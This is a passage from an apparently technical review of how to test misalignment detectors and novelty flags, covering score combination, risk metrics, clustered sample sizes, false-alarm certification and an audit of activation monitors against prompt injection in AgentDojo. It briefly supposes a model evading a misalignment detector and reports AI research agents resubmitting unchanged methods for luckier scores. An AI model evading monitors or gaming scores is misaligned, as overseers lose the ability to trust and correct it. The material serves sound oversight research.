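The baseline leaves out the last term. The term $mv$ allows the margin to have a different effect for accusations and clearances.

AUGRC and error AUROC will agree on which model is better, since both models rank the same verdicts. The error rate at a fixed coverage is still worth reporting, because the better model's gain may occur at a coverage nobody would use.

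As a more direct check, Kalita and Singh also sorted each classifier's images into ten bands by margin and measured how well the size of the change in the classifier's outputs separated errors from correct answers within each band. On ordinary images the AUROC averaged 0.515, which is close to chance, so the size of the change added almost nothing to the margin. The same check would work for novelty.

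### ShiftGuard

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, ran this kind of comparison on an image classifier that was 92.9% accurate on the dataset CIFAR-10. The novelty score was the distance from an image's features to the average for its predicted class. Gogulapati compared it with the classifier's top probability and with the entropy of its class probabilities, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes. (With two classes, both confidence measures rank cases identically, so a misalignment detector would need only one.)

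A logistic regression fitted on 1,000 separate images combined the scores. The table gives results on 10,000 test images, with AUGRC calculated from the published accuracy and AUROC.

| Score | Error AUROC | AUGRC | Errors in the most trusted 5,000 | Error rate at 80% coverage | Error rate at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.923 | 0.0076 | 8 | 1.23% | 3.14% |
| Top probability and entropy | 0.924 | 0.0075 | 8 | 1.24% | 3.13% |
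| Distance | 0.822 | 0.0142 | 48 | 3.36% | 5.12% |
| All three | 0.881 | 0.0103 | 34 | 2.14% | 3.18% |

Adding distance to the two confidence measures lowered the error AUROC by 0.042 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049, from resampling the test images). Most of the loss in performance was among the most trusted verdicts, and it had nearly disappeared by 90% coverage.

An ideal predictor can ignore a useless signal, so an extra signal should never make it worse. The drop therefore shows that this regression used distance badly, and distance may still contain extra information. Gogulapati suggests that the confident images all had nearly the same confidence, so even a modest weight on distance could reorder them. That seems plausible, though nobody has tested it.

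*ShiftGuard* also doesn't settle what happens under shift, because all the test images were of the familiar kind. The distance score could only measure small differences between ordinary photographs, and the test largely lacked confident errors on unfamiliar cases, where novelty should help most. Gogulapati used one training run and a simple distance that ignores correlations between features.

### Image classifiers under shift

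Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested five image classifiers on 77 shifted collections, mostly artificial corruptions with some naturally difficult photographs and artistic renditions. Distance scores alone generally predicted errors less well than confidence did. On one classifier, the error AUROC averaged 0.854 for confidence and 0.423 for Mahalanobis distance.

Their own method, CANARY, combines confidence with a more selective distance. It discards the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, since distances in those directions mostly repeat what confidence already measures. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. It then converts confidence and distance to percentiles among correctly classified validation images, so that 1 means most typical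 and 0 least, and combines them as

$$S=w\ln p_{\text{confidence}}+(1-w)\ln p_{\text{distance}}.$$

Shin and Kim chose $w$ using only ordinary data. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so confidence always had most of the weight. The combination matched or beat confidence alone on excess AURC in 382 of the 385 tests, but the gains were small. On the three classifiers with full published results, the average error AUROC rose by 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009, with the largest gain where confidence was weakest.

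A signal's performance on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to confidence. Comparing an image only with its predicted class, instead of with all classes, raised the distance's own AUROC by 5.6 points but raised the AUROC of distance and confidence combined by only about 0.2 points on ordinary images. The choice mattered more on the difficult photographs, where comparing with all classes could make the combination worse than confidence alone. A similar design for misalignment would compare each cleared case only with validation cases that the detector had correctly cleared.

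Kalita and Singh found a much larger gain under shift, but it depended on having labelled images with the same corruption. On noisy images, where their classifiers were on average 38 points more confident than accurate, adding the consistency measures raised AUROC by 0.13 when the combination was fitted on labelled images with the same noise. When it was fitted on the other families of corruption, the gain was 0.002. On blurred images, a combination fitted on the other families lowered AUROC by 0.046. A study could overstate the value of novelty in the same way if it fits its error predictor on some transcripts from an organism and tests it on others from the same organism.

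Novelty looks more promising when something pushes a classifier towards confident errors. Kalita and Singh altered images to mislead classifiers, then tried to tell the altered images from ordinary ones. As the attack grew stronger, the AUROC for confidence fell from 0.37 to 0.02, because the attack made the wrong answers very confident. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.72 to 0.88. These figures measure how well each score detected attacked images rather than errors, though similar attacks nearly always changed the classifier's answer. A model that had learned to evade a misalignment detector might produce the same combination of high detector confidence and unusual activations.

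### Chest radiographs at new hospitals

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* closely follows the test of added value, although its extra signal isn't novelty. Its researchers trained two classifiers on radiographs from one US hospital. The baseline error predictor used the margin and how much the output changed when they mirrored the image. The extra signal was how strongly each finding's heatmap, which shows the regions that influenced it, was concentrated on the chest. The researchers fitted the predictor with and without this signal on half of the test patients at the original hospital, then applied both versions to the other half and to patients at Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

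For findings that the convolutional network classified as present, adding the heatmap signal changed the error AUROC by +0.002 at the original hospital, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. For the other classifier, a vision transformer, the changes were between 0 and +0.005. The confidence intervals ruled out a gain above 0.011 at any site.

In Hanoi the signal did harm because its relationship with errors had reversed. At the original hospital, findings with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the predictor learned to distrust them, but in Hanoi they were more often right. Much of the change probably came from a different mix of findings. Refitting the predictor with local labels corrected the sign but still gave no clear improvement for these findings. (It did help with missed findings at some sites.)

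The weight on novelty could reverse in the same way. A predictor fitted on the invented familiar and visible accuracy loss groups would learn to rate flagged cases as less reliable. In a test with harmless novelty and silent accuracy loss, flagged cases are more reliable, so the learned weight would make the ranking worse. This is a good reason to fit the predictor on several kinds of novelty, including harmless ones, and test it on others.

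Low correlation with confidence doesn't guarantee that a signal adds anything either. For reported findings, the heatmap signal was almost uncorrelated with the margin, yet it added nothing to it. The margin predicted errors only modestly, but it remained useful in Hanoi. Keeping the half of the convolutional network's reported findings with the largest margins lowered the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%. Choosing half by heatmap instead lowered it to 50.3%.

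### Confidently wrong language models

Language models can also be confidently wrong. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied a confidence measure called semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely they spread across the groups. A model that gives the same false answer every time has zero entropy and so looks certain.

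They added a correctness probe, trained on the model's activations to predict whether its answer would be right, and combined the two signals with a logistic regression. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers to general knowledge questions:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
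| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The combination helped Qwen most. Many of Qwen's answers had zero entropy whether they were right or wrong, and the probe could separate some of the right ones from the wrong ones. But over all four models and three sets of questions, the combination had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in only 5 of 12 comparisons. It did better with weaker entropy measures, beating the average probability of the answer's tokens in 10 of 12. So an extra signal can look useful simply because the baseline is weak.

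Each test had only about 150 questions, so the smaller differences could be noise. Phillips and colleagues also trained the probe and the combination on the same questions. Probes usually look more accurate on their own training data than on new data, so the combination may have given the probe too much weight. A novelty test should avoid this by fitting the error predictor on cases that neither the detector nor the novelty score has used.

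### Separate thresholds for novelty and confidence

In a weighted sum, high confidence can cancel out high novelty. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with double scoring, which accepts a verdict only if the case is familiar enough and the classifier is confident enough. The paper proposes two metrics for such systems, DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

For each pair of thresholds, precision is the share of accepted cases that are both familiar and correctly classified. Recall is the number of those cases divided by the number of familiar cases. DS-F1 is the highest harmonic mean of precision and recall over all pairs of thresholds. DS-AURC is the area under a risk-coverage curve that uses the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. Coverage counts only familiar cases.

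Both metrics use thresholds chosen on the test data. The search includes novelty thresholds that exclude nothing, so adding even a random novelty score cannot make the result worse. Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a fairer test, choosing thresholds with one kind of novel image and testing on another. In that test, double scoring reached an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.9% for the better single score. With thresholds chosen on the test data, double scoring reached 31.9%.

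A more serious problem for misalignment detectors is how these metrics count novel cases. The risk in DS-AURC is

$$R_{\mathrm{DS}}=\frac{\text{accepted errors on familiar cases}+\text{all accepted novel cases}}{\text{all accepted cases}}.$$

This makes sense for images of unseen classes, but a misalignment detector can be right about a novel case, and this formula counts its correct verdict as a failure. The corrected risk counts only wrong verdicts:

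$$R=\frac{\text{accepted wrong verdicts, familiar or novel}}{\text{all accepted cases}}.$$

Coverage should likewise include all cases, familiar or novel. For the invented groups, with the flag's threshold fixed and no confidence threshold, the two formulas give these results:

| Test | Accepted cases | Risk in DS-AURC | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless novelty | All 200 | 55% | 10% |
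| Familiar and harmless novelty | 100 unflagged | 19% | 10% |
| Familiar and visible accuracy loss | All 200 | 55% | 25% |
| Familiar and visible accuracy loss | 100 unflagged | 19% | 13% |

The uncorrected risk doesn't depend on whether the detector was right about novel cases, so it is the same for harmless novelty as for visible accuracy loss. The flag therefore scores better for discarding 90 harmless cases, even though the detector was right about 81 of them.

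F1 has the same problem. In the test with harmless novelty, setting aside flagged cases raises F1 from 0.60 to 0.81 under the original definition. If every accepted correct verdict counts as a success and recall is computed over all 200 cases, setting them aside lowers F1 from 0.90 to 0.60.

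## How large and how independent must the test be?

A flag can look better than it is because researchers tuned it on the test organisms, or because the test has so few organisms that one or two can determine the result. Researchers can avoid the first problem by finalizing the flag before running it on the test organisms, but fixing the second requires more organisms.

### Fixing the detector and the flag first

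The order matters because anything researchers adjust after seeing the test results will tend to fit those results:

1. Train the detector, set its threshold on validation data, and leave both alone from then on.
2. Choose the novelty score and its reference data, then set the flag's threshold on validation cases outside the reference data.
3. Write down the test groups, the metrics, and the smallest numbers of organisms and errors that would support a conclusion.
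4. Run the detector and the flag once on every held-out group, and keep a record of runs that crash.
5. Report each group's results before pooling any of them.

Step 2 needs cases separate from the reference set, because each reference case helps determine the mean and covariance used to compute its own distance, which makes it look too ordinary. Gogulapati kept the two sets apart for this reason. The effect can be very large for Mahalanobis distance. With 1,000 reference cases and normally distributed activations in 500 dimensions, the average squared distance is about 500 for the reference cases and about 1,000 for new cases of the same kind, so a threshold set on the reference cases would flag nearly all new cases.

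### Which groups to include

Researchers make most model organisms by fine-tuning, and a flag computed from activations might respond only to the fine-tuning. Such a flag would fire on every organism and could seem to predict the detector's errors, but it would fire just as often on a model fine-tuned to answer customers' questions. The test therefore needs benign fine-tuned models, preferably made with the same training method and a similar amount of data as the organisms.

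A benign fine-tuned model isn't always harmless novelty. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models for four tasks, such as recognising harmful requests or personal information. Duan then froze the probes and updated the models. Storing the models' weights at lower precision cut AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. The fine-tuning had ordinary purposes, such as following instructions or removing personal details from text. If a detector loses accuracy on a model like this, a novelty alarm is correct even though the model is harmless.

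Measuring that loss requires both misaligned and honest cases. One way to get misaligned cases is to instruct the benign model to lie. New environments also need both kinds, unlike MOOD's Swahili set, which had only safe conversations.

Duan also found that realigning the updated model's activations with the original model's, which needs no labels, restored the probe in all 111 cases that needed repair. A developer who would do this in deployment should also do it in the test, but has to specify the procedure in advance as part of the detector.

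The organisms should vary in how they were made as well as in what they do wrong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They matched how often the models showed each quirk, then tested whether tools that read activations could identify it. Success depended heavily on the training method, and the ranking of methods often changed with the quirk or the base model. Transferring a quirk by training a different base model on the quirky model's outputs cut the average success of activation oracles from 41% to 16%.

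These experiments tested quirk identification in models with about a billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to lie detectors. But they are a good reason to build test organisms with more than one recipe. Szablewski and colleagues also retrained one family of organisms with the training data in a different order and got nearly the same results, so adding ten such reruns to a test would provide very little information despite raising the number of organisms by ten.

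### Leaks between validation and test

Shared base models are the hardest source of leakage to avoid. Hollinsworth and colleagues' eight organisms all share one base model, and Cooney and colleagues' 13 share two closely related ones. If a developer validates a detector on some of these organisms and tests it on the others, the test presents new hidden behaviours in a familiar base model. The developer could measure how much this familiarity helps by holding out every organism built on one base model, then repeating this for each base model.

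Prompts shared between the training and test sets are easier to catch. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) checked a published benchmark for predicting refusals and found that 207 of its 969 test requests also appeared in its training set. The overlap made little difference to a monitor combining text and activations, whose AUROC was 0.935 on all the requests and 0.943 on the unseen ones. The same overlap could distort the results for a novelty flag more, because a repeated prompt lowers a test case's novelty score. Cooney and colleagues avoided this in their tests of instructed lying by using different questions and system prompts for tuning and testing.

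Test data can also leak into the threshold. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes as monitors of AI agents, they set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on the test's own harmless steps. This allows a fair comparison between monitors, but it doesn't show what false alarm rate a threshold set on other data would give on the test.

The least obvious leak comes from trying several flags and reporting the best. Suppose ten worthless flags each have a true error AUROC of 0.5, and the test measures each one independently with a standard error of 0.07. The best of the ten will score about 0.61 on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had this problem on a larger scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents proposed roughly 150 training methods for each of ten alignment failures, and some resubmitted an unchanged method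 in the hope of a luckier score. The paper treated its held-out benchmark as validation data because it was used to choose among the leading methods, and a separate behavioural audit served as the test.

### Why 1,600 transcripts may be worth 39

Transcripts from one organism share a base model, training data and hidden behaviour. If the detector misses one of the organism's lies, it will probably miss others, so a second miss adds less information than a miss on a different organism would.

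The usual way to measure this uses the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the correlation between the detector's errors on two transcripts from the same organism. With $m$ transcripts from each organism and $n$ in total, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. Take 8 organisms, 200 transcripts from each and a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is $1+199\times0.2=40.8$, so the 1,600 transcripts carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. Here are some other designs with the same correlation:

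| Organisms | Transcripts from each | Total | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 4.8 | 33 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 40.8 | 39 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 400.8 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 8.8 | 182 |

With eight organisms, the effective sample size cannot exceed $8/0.2=40$, no matter how many transcripts there are. Spreading the same 1,600 transcripts over 40 organisms would more than quadruple the effective sample size.

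If the detector is wrong on 25% of the 1,600 transcripts, treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, but the correct figure is about 6.9. The smaller figure would make a 5-point difference between two error rates look decisive when it could easily be chance.

At an error rate of 25%, a correlation of 0.2 means only that the organisms' error rates have a standard deviation of about 19 points. Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe varied more than that, catching between 5% and 94% of the lies depending on the organism. Its eight recall figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.3, at which 1,600 transcripts would provide about as much information as 26 independent ones.

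Clustering has large effects in other evaluations of language models too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Asking a model to judge the same item repeatedly is even less informative. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item were worth between one and two independent ratings.

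It is easy to overlook clustering when calculating error bars. Duan gives a 95% interval of 39.8% to 47.0% for how often one type of fine-tuning badly damaged a probe, based on 720 results. But those results come from only six fine-tuned models, each tested with four kinds of probe at six layers and with five random subsets of the training data. Duan calculates the interval as if all 720 results were independent, so it is probably much too narrow.

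The effective sample size of 39 applies to an average such as the overall error rate. For the correlation between a flag's firing rate and accuracy loss, the sample is the eight organisms. With that sample, a measured Pearson correlation of 0.7 would have an approximate 95% interval from 0 to 0.94. A study would need about 29 reasonably independent organisms to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

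### Resampling whole organisms

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times. For clustered data, a researcher should draw eight whole organisms from the eight with replacement, keep all their transcripts, and recalculate the metric. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, has a function for this. To compare two flags, the researcher should calculate the metric for both on each redraw and record the difference, since organisms that are hard for one flag may be hard for the other.

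Redrawing organisms with replacement works poorly when there are only eight. On average, a redraw contains about five different organisms. Any given organism is missing from about a third of the redraws, so if silent accuracy loss occurs on a single organism, the redraws without it show no such loss. Even when the organisms' averages follow a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval from the redraws contains the true mean only about 89% of the time.

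Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, warned medical researchers that many trials had too few clusters for a common version of the bootstrap. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, about 50 clusters is a standard minimum. With 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

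Other methods work better with few clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, recommends the wild cluster bootstrap for most regressions. Each redraw keeps every cluster and randomly chooses whether to reverse the signs of all its residuals. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size tested. None of these methods provides information about kinds of organism that the test left out. With eight organisms, a study should also report all eight firing rates and accuracy losses, so readers can see whether one organism produced the result.

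### Certifying a limit on false alarms

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a threshold causes false alarms on no more than 5% of honest cases. The safest threshold that the data can support is the highest score among $m$ honest calibration cases, with an alarm only for scores above it.

The chosen threshold is too low only if every calibration case falls below the score that exactly 5% of all honest cases exceed. For $m$ independent cases, the probability of this is $0.95^m$, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. So the developer needs at least 59 independent honest cases to certify a 5% limit. A 10% limit takes 29 cases and a 1% limit takes 299.

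With more cases, the developer can use a less strict threshold. For a limit $\alpha$, the $r$-th highest score qualifies at 95% confidence if

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{m-j}\le 0.05.$$

With 100 cases and a 5% limit, the second-highest score is the lowest that qualifies. The same calculation works for a novelty flag, with correct verdicts in place of honest cases. It can also limit the error rate among unflagged verdicts, as in ShiftGuard, where Gogulapati had to correct for choosing among 315 candidate rules. That correction would raise the minimum from 59 cases to 171.

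Certification says nothing about how many misaligned cases the detector catches. A threshold so high that no case ever exceeds it would pass easily.

The 59 cases must also be independent, which 59 transcripts from one organism are not. For clustered cases, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a model that represents the clustering directly, such as a beta-binomial, which lets each cluster have its own rate. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula, because the exact formula needs a whole number of independent trials.

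More basically, the guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. A new organism violates this assumption because it is chosen to differ from the validation data. Kaur makes the general argument that a clean test can't cover a different population, since all the harmful cases might lie in a region that almost never comes up in the test but comes up constantly in deployment. A certificate from validation data can therefore limit false alarms on familiar cases but not on an unfamiliar model.

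One could try to certify the flag across organisms by treating each organism as a single case. Suppose the detector loses accuracy on eight organisms and the flag gives a warning on all eight. The exact 95% upper bound on the flag's miss rate for such organisms is still 31%. Lowering this bound to 5% would take 59 organisms with no misses. AuditBench has 56 organisms, but they cover only 14 behaviours, so they are far from independent. Also, a model that became misaligned through ordinary training would not come from the population of organisms that researchers build.

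### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao's audit, published in October 2026, tested how carefully chosen thresholds perform on new cases. The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the output of a tool that an AI agent uses. Monitors read the agent's state just after it received the hidden instructions and predicted whether it would carry them out. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case up to ten times. Gao fixed the monitors and thresholds in advance, ran the test once and kept the failed runs in the record.

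One monitor, a probe on the average activation, had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts. At the threshold meant to give false alarms on at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. At the 10% threshold, it detected four. Allowing for the small sample, the true detection rate at the 5% threshold was probably below 8%.

The AUROC and the detection rate differ so much partly because of how Gao set the threshold. Gao took the highest score among the safe attempts in each of the 100 calibration cases, and the 5% limit required setting the threshold at the second-highest of those 100 scores. A few safe attempts with very high scores barely affect AUROC, but they can raise a threshold set this way above the score of every unsafe attempt.

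The 10% thresholds failed in the other direction for Gao's main monitors. Calibration had certified a false alarm rate of at most 8.9%. On the test, a probe on the last token's activation raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). A monitor based on the visible text and one combining text with activations each raised 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Only the users' tasks were new, while the agent and benchmark stayed the same, and a new model organism would usually be a bigger change.

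False alarms were also unevenly spread across tasks. At the 5% threshold, the text monitor's false alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging app Slack. A certificate for the overall rate does not guarantee the same rate for a particular group of tasks.

In a second test, on agents using business software, a probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent calibration cases. That was too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false alarm rate, so no threshold qualified and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reported this as an abstention because a false alarm rate of zero would have looked like a success.

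The AgentDojo result covers only one attack and one fairly small model, with two fewer positive cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general. On a different task, adding activations to a text monitor raised the share of high-stakes requests it detected at the 5% threshold from 38% to 64%.

### From alarms per step to alarms per task

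An agent may take many steps to complete a task, and a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless step sets off an alarm with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If steps were independent, an alarm rate of 5% per step would produce at least one alarm in 23% of five-step tasks, 40% of ten-step tasks and 64% of twenty-step tasks. Steps in a real task are rarely independent. For ten-step tasks, the rate per task could be as low as 5%, if an alarm on one step always meant an alarm on all ten, or as high as 50%, if no two alarms ever fell in the same task. Researchers therefore can't work out the rate per task from the rate per step alone, however many steps they test.

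To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% over ten independent steps, a developer would need a rate of about 0.5% per step, which would take 585 independent harmless steps to certify. Calibrating on whole tasks is easier. The developer records the highest score in each harmless task and sets the threshold from those maxima. Then 59 independent tasks are enough, however the steps within a task are related, as long as future tasks come from the same population and have a similar mix of lengths. The same method works for a novelty flag that scores every step. A study that reports the flag's alarms per task should also count the detector's errors per task, so that both rates describe whole tasks.
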